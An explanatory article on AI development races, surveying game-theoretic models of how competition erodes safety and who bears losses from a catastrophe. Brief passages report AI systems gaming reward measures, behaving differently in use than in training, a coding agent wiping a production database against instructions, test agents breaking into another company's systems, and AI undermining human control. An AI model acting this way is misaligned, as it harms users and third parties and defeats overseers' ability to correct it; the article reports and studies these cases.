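# Who bears the losses if an AI race ends in catastrophe

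## The question and the ideas it rests on

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build powerful artificial intelligence first. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. Some competitors also aim for superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. If the winning system pursued aims nobody intended, the losses could fall on the developer that won, the developers that lost, people who never took part, or all of them. Researchers disagree about who would bear these losses and how the prospect of them changes what competitors do beforehand.

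### Who competes, and why haste can reduce safety

Several AI races overlap. Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describe contests among states, among firms and among researchers, each with its own incentives. A firm that arrives first may gain markets and influence over technical standards, while a state may gain military advantage and leverage over other states. Firms compete openly. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, pressed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race.

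The contest between the United States and China is better known but less certain. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. But in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. They add that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States is already doing so.

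The leader in a race is the actor ahead, and followers are the actors behind it. The winner is the actor that deploys the decisive system first, which may not be today's leader. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) cites the Chinese firm DeepSeek, whose system matched leading ones at reasoning in early 2025 and cost far less to train.

Haste can reduce safety because testing takes time and staff. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the phrase "alignment tax" for the progress a developer gives up when it checks whether its system does what people want. A developer that tests for three more months gives its rivals three months to gain on it. When one firm trims its testing, the others feel pressure to follow. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the likely result is that every firm invests less in safety than it would prefer, while their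 order in the race stays much the same. Rendall and colleagues argue that secrecy makes matters worse because it hampers public debate about the risks, and rivals who distrust each other rarely share safety research. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged chose the unsafe option more readily.

Speed tends to increase danger, but other forces can outweigh this tendency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among them. A hasty developer may also cause minor accidents, provoke a public backlash and lose the advantage it was hurrying to secure. Abraham and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model and list it as a limitation.

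### Misaligned AI and loss of control

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It need not be hostile or conscious. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, rewarding behaviour that scores well on a measure that stands in for what they want. Rendall and colleagues explain that a capable system may find ways to score well that nobody had in mind. They add that it may also behave well in training and then act differently in use, because many different goals produce the same behaviour under test and trainers cannot see which one the system has. Even an aim that sounds harmless can hurt people if the system uses up resources they need while pursuing it.

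Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment alone is not loss of control, since operators can switch off and repair many misaligned systems. Official definitions differ on how final the loss must be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The paper applies both to a real case in which a coding agent wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The case arguably meets the European definition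 but not the report's stricter one, because regaining control was easy.

People can also lose control of AI without any system working against them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system tries to undermine human control, from accidental loss of control, in which people may depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to switch it off or the ability to agree to do so. Racing can contribute to gradual as well as sudden loss of control, because competitive pressure may lead people to hand important decisions to AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists this as passive loss of control.

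### Chance, exposure and the cost of coming second

People who call a race too dangerous, or too important to lose, often fail to distinguish three quantities. The first is the chance of disaster. The second is exposure, meaning how much a particular actor loses if disaster happens. The third is how much an actor loses by coming second without a disaster, when the rival's system works as intended and the rival collects the prize.

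A measure may change one of these without changing the others. Better testing lowers the chance of disaster for everybody. A country that protects its power grid reduces its own exposure to a disaster but not the chance of one. An agreement to share the winner's gains makes coming second less bad but doesn't make any system safer.

Assumptions differ most plainly on how bad it is to come second. Abraham and colleagues give the second country a positive payoff, because it can still adopt the technology once its rival has developed it. Tan sets that payoff at roughly zero, on the view that the first state to reach AGI would dominate the second militarily, politically and economically. In models of AI races, enmity is how bad a rival's safe success is for an actor, on a scale from harmless to as bad as disaster. High enmity can make a dangerous gamble look acceptable. Rendall and colleagues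 quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, which recalls the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", that officials who cannot stand to fall behind may tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Such officials could accept that risk without thinking the disaster unlikely or mild, because of how bad they think it would be for the rival to win.

How much an actor stands to lose depends partly on what they value. A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, observes that rapid progress to superintelligence could decide whether someone in power dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. By that reasoning, an old ruler may have less to lose from a gamble than a young one, although the same catastrophe would kill them both.

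### Four ways a loss can fall

A shared loss falls on every competitor, whoever caused it, and in the simplest case it falls on all of them equally. Some of the physicists building the atomic bomb feared that the first explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated before the test that the probability was very low. If the bomb had ignited the atmosphere, the country that built it would have perished along with its enemies, which is why *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the episode as a close parallel to the AI race.

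A private loss falls only on the actor that caused it. The wiped database is close to a private loss if the business that deployed the coding agent counts as the responsible actor, because that business lost its data and its competitors kept theirs. Investment theory usually assumes private losses. Tan notes that in the standard models, a company whose project fails loses only what it invested in the project.

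A catastrophe could also harm everyone except a protected leader. A military AI might, for example, escape its operators and disable power grids around the world, while the leader's own grid keeps running because engineers had cut it off from outside networks before deployment. Abraham and colleagues concede a milder version of this, in which one country may be better able than its rival to push the risks of unaligned AGI on to others.

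Finally, a loss may fall mainly on third parties, meaning people, firms or countries that take no part in the race. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had no part in the test but had to deal with the intrusion. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident reports as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

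Real cases mix these patterns. OpenAI presumably suffered losses too in July 2026, at least in repairs and reputation. A loss that reaches everyone can also be unequal. Dasdan calls the existential risk from AI "non-excludable", meaning that no actor can keep itself out of it. That claim is disputed, but even if it is true, some actors could still lose far more than others in any disaster that leaves survivors.

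### How severe the disaster is

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, whereas older writing on AI safety tended to treat it as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not. Stix and colleagues also see degrees, and sort events into three bands by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A "deviation" causes some harm, but less than about $1.4 billion in economic losses, which is the $1 billion threshold from a 2011 American national risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be; their example is extinction.

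For the question of who bears the loss, five steps are more useful than three.

| Step | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Contained incident | An AI agent deletes one company's database |
| Regional or sectoral disaster | A blackout across one country, or a breakdown of one industry |
| Global disaster with survivors | An engineered pandemic that spreads worldwide |
| Permanent loss of control | People live on but can never again overrule or switch off the AI systems that govern them |
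| Extinction | Nobody survives |

Who bears the losses may depend on how severe the catastrophe is. Extinction, by definition, kills everyone. Permanent loss of control leaves people alive, possibly under very unequal conditions, and a regional disaster leaves some people outside the affected region. An argument that is convincing for extinction may therefore fail for a regional disaster, and the reverse is equally possible.

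The published scenarios are of limited help with the middle of the scale. Stix and colleagues extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works. Only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate, and four of those ended in extinction. The estimated costs ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion. These totals measure the size of a disaster but not how its losses are divided. A $30 billion loss could ruin a single company or take a few hundred dollars from each of a hundred million people.

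### Why the division matters

One reason is fairness. A race exposes people to a risk that most of them have no say in, and some of them would gain little even if it went well. A country without an AI industry could be harmed because two rivals rushed, and get none of the benefits if they succeeded. This objection is valid even if it would change nobody's behavior.

The other reason is that expected losses affect behaviour. An actor has more reason to be careful if it expects to bear the losses from its own mistakes than if it expects them to fall on others. Economists call harm to others an externality and have studied it for at least a century, usually in cases where the harm falls wholly on outsiders. When a loss is shared, the actor that takes the risk and its rival both suffer if things go wrong, and each can suffer from the other's mistake without having made one itself. It is not obvious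 how competitors respond to that, so researchers use game theory to study it.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory describes a contest by its players, the choices open to them and each player's payoff under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that shows how good or bad an outcome is for a player; it need not be money. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example drawn from nuclear arms, in which two states each decide whether to build a weapon. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1. A state that builds alone takes 2 from its rival. If both build, neither can take anything, so each loses 1. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

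| | B holds off | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds off | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds off, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding off. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by holding off. Building is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both build and both get −1. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet both states would have been better off if neither had built, since each would have got 0. Game theorists call this kind of contest a prisoner's dilemma.

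Other payoffs can produce more than one equilibrium. The same essay considers two states that already have the weapons and must decide whether to strike. If both refrain, each gets 0. If only one strikes, it gets −2, because its victim retaliates, and the victim gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. Each state does better by matching what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual attack are both equilibria. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. This structure is called a stag hunt, one kind of coordination game.

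When an outcome is uncertain, players weight each payoff by its probability. Suppose an actor that deploys first gains 20 if the system is safe and loses 100 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8. If the actor halves its exposure from 100 to 50, its expected payoff rises to 13, but the disaster is just as likely. If it halves the chance of disaster instead, its expected payoff rises to 14, and its rivals are safer too. These sums leave out what the actor loses by coming second, which matters when it compares deploying first with waiting.

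## Models in which disaster strikes every competitor

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) combines the chance of disaster and the loss from coming second in one small model. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and several later models build on it.

### Choosing safety without knowing who is ahead

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

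The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution adds only 1 to its score, while capabilities can differ by as much as 10. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping precautions that the strongest team keeps.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). If there is a disaster, every team gets 0, whichever team caused it.

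Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Since every team faces the same problem, all choose the same safety level, s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

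The cut raises the competitor's chance of winning by ε/μ. A safe win is worth 1 to the competitor and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, and either winner's system works with probability s. Taking the win from a rival is therefore worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ.

The cut also raises by ε the chance that the team's own system causes a disaster. This matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. It would then lose its full payoff of 1 in a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n.

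In equilibrium, no team gains from a small change, so the two amounts are equal: se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If this value exceeds 1, the teams take complete precautions.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. Extra competitors make each team less likely to win, so each expects to suffer less often from its own carelessness, while reducing safety improves its chances of winning as much as before. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five. Nobody has measured μ or e for a real AI race, so these percentages show only the direction and rough strength of each effect.

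This leaves the teams themselves worse off. In the two-team case, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning with a system that works half the time, so each expects a payoff of 0.25. If both took complete precautions, each would still have a 50 per cent chance of winning but would expect a payoff of 0.5.

### Choosing safety when everyone knows who is ahead

The analysis changes if every team knows every team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, a second team that just overtakes has a safety and an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts second place, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s.

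The leader can take precautions up to the point where the follower is indifferent between these two options. Setting s − Δ = (1 − e)s gives s = Δ/e, so the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, again with a ceiling of 1. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety of 0.2 at full enmity and 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5. If the two teams are level, the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

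The average chance of disaster across all possible draws of capability, again with μ = 1 and e = 1, comes out as follows.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Their own capability only | 67% | 83% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

This race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about where they stand, because that knowledge gives a weak team a reason to take risks and a leader with a rival close behind a reason to hurry.

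### Equal endings and unequal losses

Every team's payoff is 0 after a disaster, but the teams do not all lose the same amount. Compared with a safe race that has the same winner, the winner's payoff drops from 1 to 0 and each losing team's drops from 1 − e to 0, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a losing team therefore loses half as much as the winner. At full enmity it loses nothing, because its payoff would have been 0 even if the race had ended safely.

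A follower in that position has no reason to be careful. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show that, with two states and public information, the follower's safety is (1 − e)Δ/e whenever the lead Δ is smaller than the enmity e. At full enmity, the follower's safety and expected payoff are both zero.

Under these payoffs, a race can be dangerous even when a disaster harms only the winner. At full enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, losing the race is already as bad for a team as a disaster, so a disaster makes only the winner worse off. The winner is still careless, because each precaution makes it less likely to win. When enmity is zero, a disaster harms the losers as much as the winner, but every team takes complete precautions because it has no reason to hurry.

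Giving followers more to lose can make them more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will donate part of its gains to good causes. Suppose enmity is 0.9, the pledge covers half the prize, and firms value the donated half at 80 per cent of what they would get from keeping it. The winner's payoff falls from 1 to 0.9, while a loser's rises from 0.1 to 0.45. Bova and colleagues show that firms then behave as if enmity were lower. In this example, the effective enmity is 0.5, and a leader with an advantage of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.22 to 0.4. The pledge works only if firms trust the winner to honour it, and a winner with transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct a court trying to enforce it.

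Whether a loser has nothing left to lose depends on how a modeller values disaster relative to defeat. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's win. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows disaster to be far worse than defeat. Each of its two states gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a rival's safe win and −C in a catastrophe, where W is the winner's advantage. Even if the winner takes everything (W = 1), the loser gets 0 and would still lose C in a catastrophe.

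That gives the follower a reason for restraint, though a weaker one than the leader has. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. In a winner-takes-all contest where the leader would win 73 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, the leader joins a pausing follower once C exceeds about 0.4 times the value of winning. The follower joins a pausing leader only if C exceeds about 2.8 times that value. If the other side is racing, the thresholds rise to about 4.3 times for the leader and 13.4 times for the follower. The follower needs to fear a much worse disaster because pausing means giving up its best chance of overtaking. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

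If the disaster is human extinction, it seems more realistic to treat it as worse than defeat, since few governments would consider a rival's dominance as bad as the death of their whole population. If some people would survive, it is less clear whether a government would fear disaster or defeat more.

### When the loser's mistakes count too

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winning team's safety matters, because a reckless team that finishes second never deploys anything and so does no damage. They address an obvious objection in a footnote by counting a careless team as the winner if it produces a disastrous AI before anyone else has finished.

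The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is plausible if the first powerful system ends the race immediately. It is much less plausible if systems can cause disasters during testing or if losers keep building. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Space Race, in which the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded about two months later. If every attempt carries some risk, the loser's attempts add to the danger. Roussel and colleagues keep the winner-only assumption but list it as a limitation, since a state that comes second might still build its own superintelligence.

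Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner's precautions determine a fraction γ of overall safety and the loser's determine the rest. When neither of two states knows its capability, equilibrium safety under full enmity is proportional to γ. In the earlier example with μ = 1, where the better performer always wins, safety was 0.5 and the risk 50 per cent. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally (γ = 0.5), safety falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75 per cent.

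Safety falls because precautions become a public good: they benefit everyone, but each state bears the burden of its own. At full enmity, a state that loses gets nothing, so it does not care that its carelessness made a disaster more likely. A state that wins gets only half the protection its precautions used to provide. Assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster therefore makes a hostile race look safer than it would be if losers could cause one too.

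*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable, and counts only its own part of the loss. With three identical laboratories, each therefore takes account of only a third of the danger that its speed adds. If the total danger stays fixed as laboratories join, each has a stronger reason to hurry. If every new laboratory brings its own danger, each may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of real risk.

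### When a follower gambles

Armstrong and colleagues give each team one choice, so a follower can't wait and learn. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, two states compete over many periods. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the third level the technology is safe.

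Both states get −1 if a disaster occurs. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is less than 1. These are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so, as in their model, a disaster leaves the loser only 1 − e worse off than losing without one.

Stafford and colleagues find that a follower gambles when it would find defeat very damaging and its cruder technology has a fair chance of working. If it could tolerate defeat, or had almost no hope of winning, it would wait. In one of their worked cases, a state below the third level runs an 11 per cent chance of disaster if it deploys the most powerful version available to it, and a 1 per cent chance if it deploys a version one level weaker. A follower at the first level has to accept the 11 per cent risk to compete immediately. Once it reaches the second level, it can deploy an equally capable version at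 a 1 per cent risk.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case a tie is the worst position. Much of the difference comes from what competitors can expect if they hold back. Tied states in the first model can each deploy a weaker version and still hope to win, or wait for a safe one, while a tied team in the second is certain to lose if it takes slightly more care than its rival.

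A follower that takes big risks can make the leader more reckless too. The leader may deploy a riskier version of its AI to end the race before the follower causes a disaster that would harm them both. This motive disappears when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

Stafford and colleagues also show that safer technology can make disaster more likely. They take a case with an enmity of 0.3, a leader and a follower, and vary the risk of deploying the most powerful version available. When that risk is between about 17 and 20 per cent, the follower can hold back and the leader can settle for a weaker version. Below about 17 per cent, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. With the parameters used in the draft, cutting the risk from 18 to 16 per cent therefore raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 9 per cent to about 17 per cent. Large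 enough improvements make the race safer again.

Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation: each state takes the gamble because the odds have improved, though it would lose as much in a disaster as before. They distinguish it from moral hazard, in which an actor takes more risk because somebody else will bear the harm.

Stafford and colleagues labelled their November 2022 draft preliminary, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) still cites it as a 2022 work. They prove their main results for limited ranges of the parameters and rely on numerical calculation elsewhere. Where the model has several equilibria, they study the one with the lowest risk, so real competitors who failed to coordinate could face a higher risk.

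### Luck, information and decisive races

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest performance always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2024) add luck. A state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety, but state i beats state j with probability e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 5 and 99 per cent of the time when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

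A race is decisive when a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a competitor's chance of winning much more than it would in a race decided mostly by luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the atomic bomb project became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were far surer that a bomb was feasible, and secrecy had begun to replace publication.

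Luck also weakens the conclusion that knowledge is dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, a follower that finds itself far behind has less reason to gamble, but states that find themselves nearly level both cut corners. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (m). In an example with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge.

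Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the private case with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have calmed that race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues picked their historical cases to illustrate the model, and none measures how much safety a state gave up, so the cases are weak evidence that the model is right.

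### Where the equal loss comes from

These researchers all assume an equal loss when they set the payoffs, rather than deriving it from an account of what a misaligned AI would do. Emery-Xu and colleagues write, "We assume that the disaster affects all states equally," and their note on that sentence adds only that igniting the atmosphere would be equally bad for every state. Roussel and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that loss of control threatens the developer and its rival alike, but they do not test this claim.

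Bova and colleagues point out that disasters short of extinction would also fit the payoffs. If a misaligned system wrecked critical infrastructure and governments responded by banning the technology, every firm would lose its prize even if society eventually recovered. The firms would lose equally in that case because of a political decision, so a partial ban that spared some of them would make their losses unequal.

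In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them. The leading firm earns more, so it has more to lose. Neither firm's payoff includes harm to the public, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down together if they took such harm into account. Gan also leaves out losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. The two models are therefore little help in assessing losses to third parties, who could suffer most in a disaster that left the firms' owners alive but poorer.

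In one extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that a disaster is equally bad for every competitor. They suppose that democracies would mind a disaster more than autocracies would, by analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. When states mind disaster less on average, safety falls. A democracy also takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy, because the autocracy has less to lose.

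Models with private losses leave out the shared loss. Tan includes it and derives the cancellation effect, in which a loss that falls equally on both competitors does not affect the choice between deploying first and coming second.

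## Whether a shared loss restrains the race

If a disaster destroys every competitor in a race, none of them can enjoy winning. Tan's cancellation effect implies that such a shared loss, however large, is still not a strong reason to slow down once the race is under way. Other researchers also assume a shared loss but conclude that a bad enough disaster can make restraint stable. Tan and these researchers disagree mainly about what happens when one competitor holds back.

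### How the loss drops out of the choice

Tan models two players, with the United States and China in mind. One deploys AGI first and the other comes second. V is the value of AGI, S is the share of that value that goes to the player in second place, and I is the cost of deploying. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are:

Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

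Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan assumes that a disaster hurts the player that waited as badly as the player that deployed, so the expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs. To find out when deploying beats coming second, he sets the two payoffs equal. The expected loss cancels, leaving V = I / [(1 − 2S)π], which Tan calls the preemption threshold. Because of this cancellation effect, the threshold does not depend on D. When V is above the threshold, each player would rather deploy than let its rival do so.

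Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a player gives up 1 to deploy it, and each player loses 100 in a disaster. The preemption threshold is 1/0.8, or 1.25. If AGI is worth 10, a player that deploys first expects 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and a player that comes second expects −20, so deploying first is better by 7. If each player loses 1,000 in a disaster instead, the expected payoffs are −193 and −200, and deploying first is still better by 7.

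The chance of disaster, by contrast, does affect the preemption threshold. If the probability of a safe system falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the threshold doubles to 2.5, because an unreliable system is less likely to deliver the prize. Tan's players respond to danger only for this reason.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that faces a credible threat of retaliation can survive by not attacking, so its payoff from waiting is about 0. Only the attacker's payoff then includes the expected loss, and the threshold for striking first becomes [I + (1 − π)D] / π, where π is now the chance that the strike succeeds. With the same figures, that threshold is 26.25 instead of 1.25, entirely because of what happens to the player that waits.

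### The suicide region

A player with no rival would compare deploying AGI with doing nothing, which is worth 0. Deploying is better only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π], which Tan calls the survival threshold. When the winner takes everything, the formula is the same as the one for a nuclear first strike, so the survival threshold in the example is also 26.25.

Between 1.25 and 26.25, a player deploys to avoid coming second even though it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the suicide region. The table shows how a larger loss changes this range. The last column gives the value at which deployment would benefit the two players combined. This value is higher than the survival threshold because a player that counts its own loss still ignores its rival's.

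| Loss to each player | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Threshold for both players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 501.25 |

The width of the suicide region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. (Tan subtracts in the opposite order, which would make the width negative.) The width grows from 25 to 250 when the loss grows tenfold. In this model, a larger loss doesn't change when the players deploy, but it makes deploying at that point a worse decision.

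A larger prize for second place does make the racers wait. If the follower gets 40 per cent of the value, the preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 6.25. The suicide region disappears when the follower's share reaches about 49 per cent. Tan adds that the cancellation also holds in a race with more than two players, because the same loss appears in everyone's payoff.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a quite different model, in which firms must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dividing the industry's resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed. The model supports Tan's claim that rational competitors may run a race they expect to regret, but it does not by itself support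 his stronger claim that the size of the disaster is irrelevant.

### Models in which a large loss makes restraint stable

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

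In this example, A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.2 and c = 30. The first number in each cell is country 1's expected payoff.

| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps to baseline | 60, 60 | 6, 54 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 54, 6 | 30, 30 |

If country 2 keeps to the baseline, country 1 does better by keeping to it too. Acceleration would raise country 1's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent, a gain worth 0.3 × 80 = 24, but would also bring a loss of 30. In general, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when the loss, c, exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the first-mover advantage, A − B, multiplied by the extra chance of winning it. A loss smaller than the full advantage can therefore be enough. With a loss of 15 instead of 30, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and both countries would accelerate.

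If country 2 accelerates, country 1 gets 30 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. This gap of 24 is the same for any value of c, because country 1 bears the loss c either way. Tan's cancellation effect therefore occurs in this model too, but only when the rival is already racing. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint can then last even when c is too small to sustain it in a single round, provided that the baseline pace brings higher returns in the meantime. In the example where c is 15, the shortfall is 24 − 15 = 9. If there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, an extra return of just over 1 per round is enough to make up for it. If the chance is 50 per cent, the extra return has to exceed 9. It is far from obvious that the baseline pace would bring higher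 returns, since a faster developer may also have better products to sell before AGI arrives.

The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler rule. A mutual pause is stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. How much a player dreads losing doesn't matter, because the rule depends only on whether building AI alone is better than nobody building it. When the winner takes everything, the rule matches Tan's survival threshold, apart from the cost of investment.

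Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the contest over superintelligence a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage tempts the United States to race, but also makes the race extremely dangerous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the same contest in a series of games, adds risks that accumulate over time, and suggests that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

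### How bad a disaster has to be

In the pause-or-race model by Roussel and colleagues, C is the cost of a catastrophe and W is the winner's advantage, both measured against a safe win worth 1. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe (s = 0.85), and a pausing state that wins has none. The parameter σ represents uncertainty about the technology, and when it is small, a small advantage almost decides the race.

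Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win and an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one pauses, the other wins about 82 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of about 0.695 − 0.1226C. So if one state pauses, the other does better by pausing too once C exceeds about 1.6.

A state whose rival is racing needs a much stronger reason to pause. If it pauses, it wins about 18 per cent of the time, and its expected payoff is about 0.182 − 0.1226C. If it races too, its expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing is better only if C exceeds about 8.9.

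Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever its rival does.

The shared loss affects the choice between racing and pausing here because a pause makes a catastrophe less likely. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if both states race, about 12 per cent if one pauses and zero if both do. A state that pauses alone removes less than three percentage points of risk and gives up most of its chance of winning. If its rival is already pausing, joining the pause removes the remaining risk of about 12 points.

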